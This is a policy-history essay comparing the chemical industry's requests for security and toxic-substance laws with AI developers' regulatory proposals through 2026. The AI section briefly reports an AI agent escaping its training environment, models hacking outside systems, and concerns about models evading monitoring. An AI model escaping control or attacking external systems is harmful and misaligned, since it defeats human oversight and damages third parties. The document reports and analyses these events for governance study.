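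These results do not rule out a small benefit from certification. But an auditor can certify that a company has a system for managing pollution even if its pollution is not falling. King and Lenox had argued that a code needs well-informed outsiders who can impose penalties. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's code, which a government regulator backed. On two occasions, the association that ran the nuclear code passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

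### Plant security after September 2001

Two months after the September 2001 attacks, the Council's president, Fred Webber, told a Senate subcommittee about security guidelines that any company could download. *Statement of Frederick L. Webber* says a security bill from Senator Jon Corzine "can—and should—be improved". The following June, the Council made security measures compulsory for its members. They had to sort their sites into four tiers by risk, assess each site's weaknesses and correct them. A credible outside party, such as the local police or fire department, then had to confirm the physical improvements.

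The Council's security director, Durbin (2005), said in *Chemical Facility Security* that by July 2005 members had assessed all 2,040 of their sites and spent over $2 billion on security, almost $1 million a site. But in March 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, had reported that members ran only about 7 percent of the facilities whose chemicals were hazardous enough to require a risk management plan under the Clean Air Act. No agency was monitoring security at the rest.

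If terrorists were equally likely to attack any of these facilities and the Council's code halved their chance of success, the code would have reduced the overall danger by only 3.5 percent. That figure probably understates the code's value, because members made about 90 percent of the country's basic industrial chemicals and many of their plants were large. But the code did not protect a town next to a non-member's storage tanks, and an attack there would have frightened the neighbors of every chemical plant.

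In October 2002 the heads of homeland security and the EPA said that voluntary efforts alone were not enough, according to GAO's *Homeland Security*. By March 2003 the Council was urging Congress to make all chemical facilities assess and correct their weaknesses (Oil & Gas Journal's *Chemical industry endorses government plant security reports* (2003)). Durbin later cited an official's estimate that about 20 percent of high-risk facilities had not taken steps comparable to those of Council members. He asked Congress to give the Department of Homeland Security the power to inspect facilities and punish violations. He did so because the Council wanted "a level playing field", according to ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* (2005).

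### What the Council asked for and resisted

The Council wanted the law to set goals and let each company decide how to meet them. It also wanted DHS to give members credit for work they had already done under the code. Durbin insisted they were not asking for "anything less stringent than everybody else". He also wanted companies' security assessments kept secret, because terrorists could use them as a guide. That was a reasonable concern, though secrecy would make it harder for neighbors to judge whether a plant was safe.

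The main dispute was over inherently safer technology, which means changing a process so that there is less to attack, for instance by using a less toxic chemical or storing less of it. Environmental groups wanted the law to require companies at least to consider such changes. Most industry officials who spoke to GAO in 2006 opposed a requirement to make them, because the changes might be extremely expensive or merely move the danger elsewhere. A plant that stored less chlorine, for example, might need more deliveries by road. DHS shared the concern about moving the danger. But guards and fences leave the chemical in place, so they don't protect the neighbors if an attack succeeds. The companies had already paid for guards and fences, and redesigning their plants would have been a new expense.

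Congress passed a law in 2006 that gave the Council most of what it wanted. The law let DHS inspect facilities and close repeat offenders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* (2006). It did not settle whether companies had to consider safer technology or whether federal rules would override state ones. The industry continued to resist a requirement to consider safer technology. In 2010 SOCMA, an association of specialty chemical makers, supported a Senate bill to continue the DHS program but strongly opposed a House bill that would have required safer technology.

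### How the federal program worked

In 2007 DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS. The program had four main steps:

1. A facility had to report to DHS if it held more than a set amount of any of over 300 listed chemicals.
2. DHS used the reports to decide which facilities were high-risk, based mainly on how much of each chemical they had and how concentrated it was. It then placed the high-risk facilities in four tiers.
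3. Each high-risk facility assessed its weaknesses and wrote a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 standards on such matters as fences, access, computer security and background checks, but the facility could choose its own methods.
4. Inspectors visited about every two years to check that the facility was following its plan, and DHS could order it to correct any failures.

In 2023 the program covered about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Congress had exempted some others, including public water systems and plants under the Coast Guard's security rules. Inspectors found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control of mislabeled chemicals, and missing background checks. DHS also checked about 500,000 people who had or wanted access to these facilities against the government's terrorist watchlist,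 and found 13 on it.

These findings suggest that companies did not always protect themselves adequately without inspections, but they do not show how much safer CFATS made the industry. GAO wanted to analyze the inspection records but found that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, no longer kept them in a reliable form.

### The lapse in July 2023

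The law behind CFATS was temporary, and Congress had extended it four times, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension just before the Senate left for its summer break (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). The program expired on 28 July, and CISA could no longer inspect facilities or make them follow their security plans.

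The National Association of Chemical Distributors had pressed Congress to keep the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. After the program expired, the association said that facilities were left to face security threats "on their own" (Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*). 3E reports that the distributors and the American Chemistry Council later supported efforts to bring the program back, and that Representative Laurel Lee offered a related amendment to the annual defense bill.

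Congress had still not restored CFATS by September 2026, when GAO published its report. CISA's chemical security staff had fallen from 214 to 52 in a year, and the agency had stopped most of its voluntary visits to plants. Companies told GAO that the worst loss was the watchlist check, because only the government can do it. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer the check voluntarily, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems. The Council still has its own security code, so its members are again following rules that do not bind companies outside the association.

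### Why the industry wanted the law

The Council asked for a law only after it adopted its own code and Senate Democrats proposed giving the EPA control of inspections, so it may have been trying to prevent a harsher law. But by March 2003 Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and favored DHS, which made the Democrats' bill a much smaller threat. The Council still kept asking for a law for three more years. State and local rules also posed little threat, since Maryland had copied the Council's code into law and Baltimore accepted the code as a way to comply with the city's own rules.

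A federal law would have cost the Council's members less than it would have cost companies that had spent nothing on security. The Council could therefore have wanted the law to put all companies on equal terms or to burden its members' rivals. Its request for inspections and penalties supports the first explanation, since careful companies need them to stop others from cheating. Its opposition to mandatory safer technology shows that it wanted strict enforcement of measures its members had largely paid for already, rather than the strictest possible law.

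The strongest evidence that chemical companies wanted binding rules is that after CFATS lapsed in 2023, the industry's main associations asked Congress to restore inspections and penalties for their own members. A company that had backed CFATS only to avoid something worse should have been content with the lapse, because the alternative was then no program at all. Historians rarely see how an industry responds when its rules disappear, since most laws stay in force.

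This is good evidence that they wanted the program in 2023, but weaker evidence of what they had wanted 20 years earlier. Employers came to like Social Security after opposing it, and chemical companies could likewise have grown used to CFATS. Its staff gave them useful advice as well as orders. Representatives of one company told GAO that their contact at CISA had quickly brought together police, firefighters and a railroad when a campfire spread to the plant's fence. GAO interviewed only six companies, some of which CISA had recommended, so their views may not be typical.

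Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite work by Givel, who used the association's confidential documents to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. Those documents concern a code that the industry adopted in the 1980s, so they cannot show why the Council asked for a security law in 2003. But if Givel is right, the association first used a voluntary code to try to prevent regulation, and later found that it needed the government to regulate companies the code did not cover.

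## Chemical makers and the national safety laws of 1976 and 2016

Chemical companies have also asked Congress for a stricter law on the chemicals they sell than the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976, which DuPont had helped draft. They seem to have been less worried about careless competitors here than in the argument over plant security. By 2009 they were more worried about states writing their own restrictions and customers not trusting the federal law.

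### Shapiro's approach to government

Irving Shapiro, who became DuPont's chairman in 1974, believed the board had chosen him partly because it wanted someone who understood government. He thought companies should work with officials on laws that served both the public and the companies, and in 1976 he told Richard Heckert, then a senior vice-president, to help Congress and the EPA with drafts of TSCA. Maxwell and Briscoe quote Shapiro as saying ten years later that the bill was "a lot better" than it would have been if the industry had fought it "to the death".

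A "better" bill could have been more workable or just cheaper for DuPont. But Shapiro's cooperation sometimes meant accepting costs. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law that made companies pay to clean up abandoned hazardous waste sites. It was less cooperative about rules aimed at its own products, and was fighting limits on CFCs in the same years.

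### A law that was hard to use

TSCA required the EPA to regulate chemicals that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. The law did not cover pesticides, food, cosmetics or tobacco. Arnold & Porter's *TSCA Redux* (2010) describes a consensus in 1976 that companies should produce the safety data on their own chemicals.

The 1976 Act required a company to notify the EPA before making a new chemical, and the company could usually go ahead after 90 days if the agency did nothing. To order tests, the EPA generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people would be exposed to it, and then write a formal rule. Officials therefore often needed evidence of a danger before they could demand the tests that would reveal it. Maxwell and Briscoe overstate the Act's requirements when they write that it required extensive testing of any new chemical before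 a company sold it. Chemicals already on the market could stay there without any review.

The EPA also had the burden of proof when it wanted to restrict a chemical. It had to weigh the harm against the economic cost and choose the least burdensome remedy that would work. Suppose a solvent killed 20 workers a year, and the EPA could ban it, limit workers' exposure or require a warning label. To defend a ban, the agency had to estimate the costs and remaining deaths under all three options and explain why neither the limit nor the label was good enough. It might need information that only the manufacturers had.

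In 1989 the EPA banned most products containing asbestos, a mineral that causes cancer. Two years later the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. The ruling led the EPA to put less effort into restricting existing chemicals under TSCA, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). Scientists had documented the dangers of asbestos for decades, so the agency could expect more trouble restricting chemicals it knew less about.

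### Why companies wanted a stronger law

Chemical companies had reasons to be unhappy with a law this weak. Cal Dooley was president of the American Chemistry Council, the trade association that ran Responsible Care. In *It's Time to Modernize TSCA* (Dooley, 2011), he told a Senate subcommittee that there was "a fundamental lack of confidence" in the federal system. He blamed this for lawsuits, "ill-conceived" state and local laws, and "product de-selection", in which retailers and shoppers rejected products because of the chemicals in them.

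One state's ban can cost a chemical company far more than its sales in that state. Suppose a toy maker sells 20 million toys a year, 12 percent of them in a state that bans a chemical in the plastic. A substitute adds 1 cent per toy, so using it everywhere costs $200,000. Using it only in that state costs $24,000, plus $300,000 to run a separate production line. The toy maker will therefore switch everywhere, and the chemical company loses the whole account although 49 states still allow its product.

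A large retailer's ban can have the same effect, and the retailer does not have to hold a hearing or publish its evidence. A chemical company can't appeal to a court if a store drops its product for a bad reason, but it may be able to win the store back if a federal agency has examined the chemical and found it safe. That works only if people believe the agency would have restricted a dangerous chemical. Companies that want to reassure customers therefore have some reason to want a regulator with real power, as aviation executives did in the 1920s. Dooley, however, said his members would not be making their products if they didn't already believe they were safe.

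Companies also faced stricter rules abroad. The European Union's REACH law, which took effect in 2007, required manufacturers to register their chemicals and supply safety data. *Industry Safety Initiative Deserves Applause*, an editorial in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, predicted that the United States would "undoubtedly" adopt stricter rules too and praised the Council for not waiting.

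### The principles of 2009

On 4 August 2009 the Council published ten principles for a new law. Executives from Dow, Albemarle and other companies joined Dooley at the announcement, according to Environmental Protection's *American Chemistry Council Calls for TSCA Overhaul* (2009). The Council wanted the EPA to decide by set deadlines whether high-priority chemicals were safe for their intended uses. Under its proposal, the agency would consider costs when it chose restrictions, but not when it judged safety. The agency could order tests without first proving a risk, and could ban a chemical if necessary.

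A coalition of environmental and health groups published a rival platform the same day. Richard Denison of the Environmental Defense Fund, a member of the coalition, welcomed the Council's move beyond "rhetorical flourishes" but identified three key differences between the two lists (Denison (2009)). The EPA released its own principles eight weeks later. Crowell & Moring's *EPA Releases Broad Chemical Reform Principles and Seeks Industry Data* (2009) attributed the push for reform partly to changes abroad, such as REACH.

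The Council's ten principles did not mention federal pre-emption of state rules, but Dooley raised it in his 2011 testimony. He argued that state and local governments lacked the expertise to regulate chemicals and that the country's founders had given Congress authority over interstate commerce. He said a federal law should leave states and cities "no longer motivated to act on their own".

In July 2012 a Senate committee approved a revised Safe Chemicals Act. Denison (2012), in *The new Safe Chemicals Act fulfills every detail of ACC's 10 "Principles"*, argued that the bill closely matched the Council's list, although the Council's statements about the bill gave no sign of this. Denison was campaigning for reform, and principles this broad can fit very different bills. Still, the Council's coolness suggests that it wanted things it had not listed, probably including pre-emption.

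### The bargain of 2016

In his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2026), Representative Paul Tonko, a New York Democrat who took part in the negotiations over the Lautenberg Act, recalled years of bipartisan meetings and roundtables. According to Karyn Schmidt, a lawyer who has represented trade associations, in the Environmental Law Institute's *TSCA Legislative Action in 2026* (2026), businesses wanted a predictable and credible federal system. Environmental groups and other nonprofits wanted more openness, unions wanted safer workplaces, and animal rights groups wanted fewer animal tests. President Obama signed the act, named after a late senator who had long campaigned for reform, on 22 June 2016.

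| Subject | Under the 1976 Act | Since June 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemicals | A company could usually start production if the EPA did not act in time | The EPA must make a safety finding first |
| Existing chemicals | The EPA had no duty to review them | The EPA must choose priorities and evaluate them by set deadlines |
| Costs | Part of deciding whether a risk was unreasonable | Excluded from the judgment of risk, but considered in choosing restrictions |
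| Fees from industry | Small | Up to $25 million a year or 25 percent of the program's costs, whichever is lower |
| State rules | States were mostly free to act where the EPA had not | Federal reviews and decisions block many state restrictions |

The 2016 law gave environmental groups a health-based standard that the EPA had to apply, and it gave companies limits on what states could do. Companies also stood to gain from the deadlines for EPA decisions, since a manufacturer waiting for a decision can't easily plan a factory or reassure its customers.

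### How pre-emption works for one chemical

*Chemicals in Commerce* (2026), a memo by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, summarizes the rule that states may not regulate a chemical while the EPA is evaluating it or after the EPA has found that it poses no unreasonable risk. The dates and exceptions matter a great deal in practice, as the case of 1,2-dichloroethane shows. Manufacturers use this chemical mainly to make vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic.

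1. In December 2019 the EPA made 1,2-dichloroethane a high priority, which did not yet restrict the states.
2. In 2020 the agency published the scope of its evaluation, listing the uses and hazards it would study. States could no longer adopt new restrictions on those uses, but they could keep enforcing the ones they had.
3. The EPA had three years from the start to finish, or three and a half with an extension. It missed even the later date, in mid-2023, and the states became free to act again.
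4. In May 2026 the EPA published its evaluation. It found an unreasonable risk to workers from 15 uses, but none to consumers or the general public. Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026) notes that the agency did not consider costs in making this judgment.
5. The EPA now has a year to propose restrictions and two years to make them final. States can act in the meantime. Once the federal rule takes effect, it will generally override state restrictions that address the same uses and risks.

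State restrictions adopted before 22 April 2016 remain in force, and states can apply for a waiver from pre-emption. Companies lose some of their protection from state laws whenever the EPA is late. They also lose some if the agency studies fewer uses, because pre-emption covers only what the agency evaluated.

### Ten years of results

Tens of thousands of chemicals are on the market, and by mid-2026 the EPA had completed evaluations of 22, counting from the list in Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026). Of the 20 chemicals that the agency designated high-priority in December 2019, ten still had no final evaluation three years after the last legal deadline. A community group sued over the delays and won a court-supervised agreement that the EPA would finish 11 evaluations in 2026, but the agency had finished only one by July.

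Restrictions have been even slower. Ten years after the Lautenberg Act, the EPA had issued final rules for only five of the chemicals it had evaluated. The rule on methylene chloride, a paint stripper that causes cancer, bans roughly half of the uses the EPA assessed, including consumer uses. The rule on chrysotile asbestos ends imports after a phase-out, though one use at a federal nuclear site can continue until 2037. The other three rules cover carbon tetrachloride and the solvents trichloroethylene and perchloroethylene. The EPA should have issued a final rule on another solvent, 1-bromopropane, by August 2022, two years after evaluating it, but had not done so by mid-2026.

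Companies or their trade associations challenged all five rules in court. The Council led the challenge to the trichloroethylene rule. Other groups sued because they thought the EPA had done too little. Lotshaw (2024), in *Trade Group, Enviros Clash Over EPA Methylene Chloride Rule*, reported that the Council wanted the court to reject the methylene chloride bans, while the Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the rule did not go far enough. In May 2026 the Yurok Tribe won a case over decaBDE, a flame retardant. The court found that the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving the chemical unregulated in wastewater and recyclable goods, among other places.

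### The industry's complaints and the replies

The law gives the EPA 90 days to review a new chemical, but the agency regularly takes longer. On 1 June 2026 it had a backlog of 571 submissions. At a House hearing in 2025, witnesses complained that the delays kept innovative products off the market and hurt American manufacturers abroad. Others at the hearing blamed the delays on the companies that submitted the chemicals. Both could be right, since a company can file poor data with an understaffed agency. In 2011 Dooley told senators that the existing process for approving new chemicals had "stood the test of time". The 2016 law changed that process by requiring a safety finding, and faster reviews are now among the industry's main demands.

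Companies object to the "whole chemical" approach that the EPA adopted in 2024 for existing chemicals, in which it studies all of a chemical's uses and reaches one verdict. They say this treats harmless uses as dangerous. Environmental groups have argued that the law requires the EPA to consider the uses together, because one person may be exposed in several ways. If three products each give someone 40 percent of the highest safe dose, each looks safe by itself, but together they give 120 percent.

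Companies also want the EPA to assume, at least in some cases, that workers wear protective equipment. Unions reply that the agency should first determine how dangerous a chemical is, then consider gloves and masks when it decides what to do about it. The EPA said in 2024 that assuming workers had protection could make it underestimate their risk.

Manufacturers make their strongest argument against bans. The asbestos rule sets an exposure limit to protect workers during the phase-out, and companies argue that if the limit is safe enough for those years, a factory that meets it should be allowed to continue afterward. The law requires the EPA to regulate only "to the extent necessary", which the companies read as a cap on how strict a rule can be. One possible answer is that a limit protects workers only if every factory complies year after year, while a ban is easier to check. The EPA may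 also accept some risk for a few years that it would not accept permanently.

### Attempts to loosen the law

In May 2025, under the Trump administration, the EPA told the Fifth Circuit that it would no longer defend two positions behind its methylene chloride rule (Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent*, 2025). That September, the agency proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately, leave some uses out of its evaluations and take protective equipment into account. Business groups largely supported the proposal. The attorneys general of 15 states opposed it, as did activists in the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, usually associated with the administration's health secretary.

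Republicans in both houses of Congress also drafted amendments. The EPA's power to collect fees was due to expire in September 2026, which gave them an opportunity. The Senate draft mostly aimed to speed up reviews of new chemicals. Environmental groups called it "worse than we could have imagined" (Borst, 2026, *Senate Republicans release draft TSCA reform bill*).

The House draft went further. When evaluating an existing chemical, the EPA would consider only hazards and exposures that were "more likely than not" to result in an unreasonable risk. This would narrow the agency's work but could leave out some of the worst dangers. Suppose one exposure has a 30 percent chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 60 percent chance of killing ten. The EPA would have to ignore the first and study the second, even though the expected death tolls are 300 and 6.

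Congress put off the amendments as the November elections approached and extended the fees only until 11 December (Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). Democrats then won both houses. Aidala (2026), in *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought the outgoing Congress might still renew the fees but would probably not make larger changes to the law.

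### What the companies wanted

The Council's request in 2009 looks defensive, because Democrats controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress, and the EPA was about to publish its own plans for a stronger law. But the Council kept negotiating even after Republicans took the House in 2011 and the Senate in 2015, when a harsh federal law became much less likely. The continuing threat from state legislatures and retailers explains this better than fear of Congress does.

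Some companies may also have expected the law to cost them less than it cost their competitors. The Council asked the EPA to use data that companies had gathered for REACH. A large manufacturer that sold in Europe had already paid for such data, while a small one that sold only at home might have to start from nothing. This advantage would have made the law easier for large companies to accept, though there is no direct evidence that they sought the law for that reason.

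The Council may have been sincere in 2009 despite the lawsuits, because a company can want a national regulator and still think a particular ban is unjustified. But the Council had proposed that the EPA judge safety without regard to cost and have the power to ban chemicals, and it then opposed several of the resulting bans. It seems to have wanted an agency with enough authority to satisfy the public, and to have expected it to find most uses safe.

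The companies still want federal law to pre-empt state rules, though they are no longer satisfied with the law. In *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), lawyers at Wiley Rein, a firm that advises manufacturers, complained that the Senate draft did not address evaluations of existing chemicals and their effect on pre-emption, even though state restrictions were increasing.

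## AI developers' requests for rules compared with the older cases

Chemical companies wanted a stronger federal law partly to stop states from writing their own. AI developers have made the same argument, mostly against bills in California and New York, because legislation on advanced AI has largely stalled in Congress. Their requests to the federal government have changed several times since 2023.

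### From licensing to pacing

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to withdraw the license of a company that broke its safety standards. According to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a study for the research organization RAND, Altman also suggested that year an international body like the one that oversees nuclear energy. Congress did not create the agency, and by May 2025 Altman had moved away from the idea, telling another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a company released a powerful model would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

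California's legislature passed the bill SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models that cost over $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and it required their developers to assess risks and be able to shut the models down. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress rather than the states should regulate advanced AI. Anthropic asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and limit the state's power to penalize companies before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes it wanted, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

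In 2025 California enacted a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but does not let officials block a model. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with comparable federal or European arrangements instead. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. When the governor signed a softened version that December, both companies expressed support but still asked for a federal law.

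Amodei said in June 2026 that Anthropic had made only modest requests, such as transparency laws and limits on chip exports, because nothing more had seemed possible. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models. In November he outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement" (AI building ever better AI), and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He still thinks a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable.

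OpenAI's recent requests are less specific about law. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for national and international standards, common measurements and a system for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Altman took a similar message to the UN Security Council that month.

### Pre-emption without a federal rule

The aviation executives of the 1920s and the chemical makers of 2016 accepted federal rules along with limits on state regulation, but AI companies have sometimes sought the limits without the federal rules. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government. Two months later the House passed a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal safety law to replace them.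 Amodei publicly opposed the provision as too blunt, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI's request in March 2025 would have left it with fewer obligations than it already had. A company can have good reasons to object to 50 different sets of state rules, but it is asking the government to bind it only if it also accepts a federal rule.

### Limits the companies would set themselves

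Under other proposals, competitors would agree on limits without waiting for a law. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and Brockman adopted the idea a week later.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads, it gives a probability to each word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability of p, its loss on that word is −ln p. Its perplexity is

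e^(average loss)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Better models have lower scores, so a company would promise not to go below an agreed score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out in detail:

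1. Loss captures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and receives feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
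2. A company could change its training so that the loss figure looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing.
3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

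Kaplan also wants companies to track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. He has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but OpenAI's own models support his first objection.

These proposals resemble the biologists' letter of 1974 more than a request for a law. But the letter named the experiments that scientists should postpone, while OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be. The 2026 White House accord is also voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

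### Who gains from a limit

Karpf noticed that Anthropic was ahead when it asked everyone to slow down. Whether restraint would benefit a leading company depends on the form it takes.

Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on an agreed test and company B's scores 90. Each improves by 10 points a quarter, so B is one quarter behind. If a rule halves both companies' rate of improvement, B will need two quarters to reach A's current score, so A's lead in time doubles. But if a rule forbids any model above 110 until safeguards improve, A will reach the limit in one quarter and have to wait there, and B will catch up a quarter later. The leading company should therefore prefer a rule that slows both, and the company behind should prefer a cap.

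Anthropic has asked for speed limits and OpenAI for caps. These requests are consistent with each company protecting its own position, which is a reason for legislators to examine the form of a limit closely, but they don't establish either company's motive. The proposals also differ less in practice, because OpenAI would raise its caps as safeguards improved and the tests Amodei wants could hold back the most advanced model first. Anthropic would also lose income from models it could otherwise have sold sooner.

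### Anthropic's requests of 2026

Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, when a strict federal law seemed unlikely. Basu calls the White House accord later that month an instruction to the companies to police themselves. Fear of a harsher law was therefore a weak motive at the time. That fear may have mattered more in November, when Amodei outlined his own law and Democrats were preparing to take control of Congress.

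Amodei has asked for much stricter rules than Anthropic wanted in 2024. Anthropic objected then to penalties before any harm had occurred, which is hard to reconcile with a law that would block dangerous models before release. Amodei attributes the change to unexpectedly fast advances in AI since the summer of 2026. That is a reasonable explanation, but Anthropic's lead over its competitors also grew between the two requests, so the change is consistent with a commercial motive too.

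Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, which it wants the law to require. Amodei also says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission, but without figures, outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up. Early in 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safety rules. The donation is better evidence that Anthropic wants regulation than an essay is, though it amounts to only a hundred-thousandth of the $2 trillion valuation the company sought as it prepared to sell shares.

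### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

OpenAI had more to defend when it proposed shared limits. One of its AI agents had escaped its closed training environment, and its models had hacked outside systems. Altman and Brockman's proposal could have been a sincere response to these events, an attempt to head off a stricter law, or both.

OpenAI accepted some disadvantage before others agreed to anything. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan then published Anthropic's figures, so OpenAI learned something in return. OpenAI also paused some of its work in September, which set it back against competitors by an amount it has not quantified.

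Brockman, however, helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that began in 2025 with over $100 million in commitments and campaigned against state AI laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Brockman gave the money as an individual, and he could reply that he wants one national standard instead of many state ones. But until Congress passes such a standard, defeating the sponsors of state laws leaves companies with fewer binding rules.

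Little of the companies' private correspondence is public. On the day of the White House accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began, according to Basu. This suggests that OpenAI did not always put safety first, but it does not explain why Altman and Brockman asked for limits later that year.

### Capture and the companies' reply

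In *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, Lindsey (2026) reviews the objections to SB 1047. Critics warned that startups would struggle to pay for compliance and that the bill would help companies such as OpenAI and Google at the expense of wider competition. Over 140 AI startups signed a letter criticizing the bill's $100 million threshold, though it exempted nearly all small developers. OpenAI and Google both opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not expect to profit from it, although they may have misjudged or hidden their interests.

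The suspicion of regulatory capture is more plausible for the kind of law Amodei wants. Outside testing, auditing and resident evaluators cost smaller companies more in proportion to their size. Regulators would also depend on the leading companies for much of their technical knowledge, as the NIH depended on molecular biologists in 1976.

Altman argues for rules partly on grounds of competition. In September 2026 he warned against letting a few entities control powerful AI, and he backed independent auditors and shared standards (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). A law that kept newcomers out would increase the concentration he warned against, so his views on how it should treat small developers will be revealing. Amodei bases his case on his idea of a "Race to the Top", though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

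Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he doesn't think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. His objection would hold even if everyone involved were sincere. Critics of Asilomar likewise complained more about who was making the decisions than about the biologists' honesty.

### Comparing the conditions

| Condition | Advanced AI in 2026 | Closest older case |
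|---|---|---|
| Number of producers | A few leaders | CFC makers in the 1980s |
| Safer substitute | None that companies could sell instead | Methyl bromide |
| Measured harm | Some incidents, but no measure of the worst dangers | Recombinant DNA in 1974 |
| Checking compliance | Difficult without access to the company | Recombinant DNA laboratories |
| Common funder | None | Private genetic engineering companies |
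| Foreign rivals | Chinese developers above all | DuPont's European competitors |
| Demand for assurance | Some, from the public and customers | Airlines in the 1920s |

Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord develop AI models, and the sixth, Nvidia, makes chips. A group of developers this small could reach an agreement about as easily as the CFC makers could. But the CFC industry was becoming harder to enter because the substitutes required large investments, whereas the cost of training a model of a given capability keeps falling. Lindsey cites a projection that a model at SB 1047's computing threshold would cost $155 million to train in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. At a steady rate of decline, the cost would fall below the bill's $100 million minimum in less than a year and a half, and the bill would no longer cover such a model.

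Better methods can also make a threshold obsolete. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 took about 3 percent of the computing power that SB 1047 set as its threshold, yet the model outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one test of ability. An early version of the bill covered any model likely to perform as well as those above the threshold. Legislators removed that clause after technology companies and trade associations objected.

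**Substitutes.** DuPont could replace one refrigerant with another and charge more for it. AI developers have no safer product to switch to. They hope better safeguards will let them continue with the one they have, much as the biologists at Asilomar hoped to continue their work with weakened bacteria. For those bacteria, the NIH set a numerical limit on the inserted DNA's chance of survival. OpenAI says only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Restrictions could also make matters worse if Kaplan is right that a limit on loss would push companies toward more hazardous training.

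By 1988 scientists in several countries could measure how much ozone had disappeared. The escape of an AI agent shows that control can fail, but not how likely a catastrophe is. The developers are therefore closer to the biologists of 1974, who acted on a danger nobody had demonstrated. The biologists then had years to test the same strain of *E. coli*, and the results let the NIH relax its rules. AI companies keep replacing their models with more capable ones, so a reassuring test result may soon be out of date.

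Air measurements exposed illegal CFC production, but they can't detect a secretly trained model. Vermeer argues that governments find information much harder to control than physical things, which would favor monitoring chips rather than models. Evaluators embedded in AI companies could see more, as inspectors could in the chemical security program that lapsed in 2023. But Anthropic lets its evaluators in voluntarily and could presumably ask them to leave.

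**Funding.** The NIH could enforce its guidelines because nearly every American laboratory in the field needed its money. AI companies get their money from customers and private investors, and the investors generally want quick growth. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The government could attach conditions to its own contracts, but a company with enough other customers could refuse.

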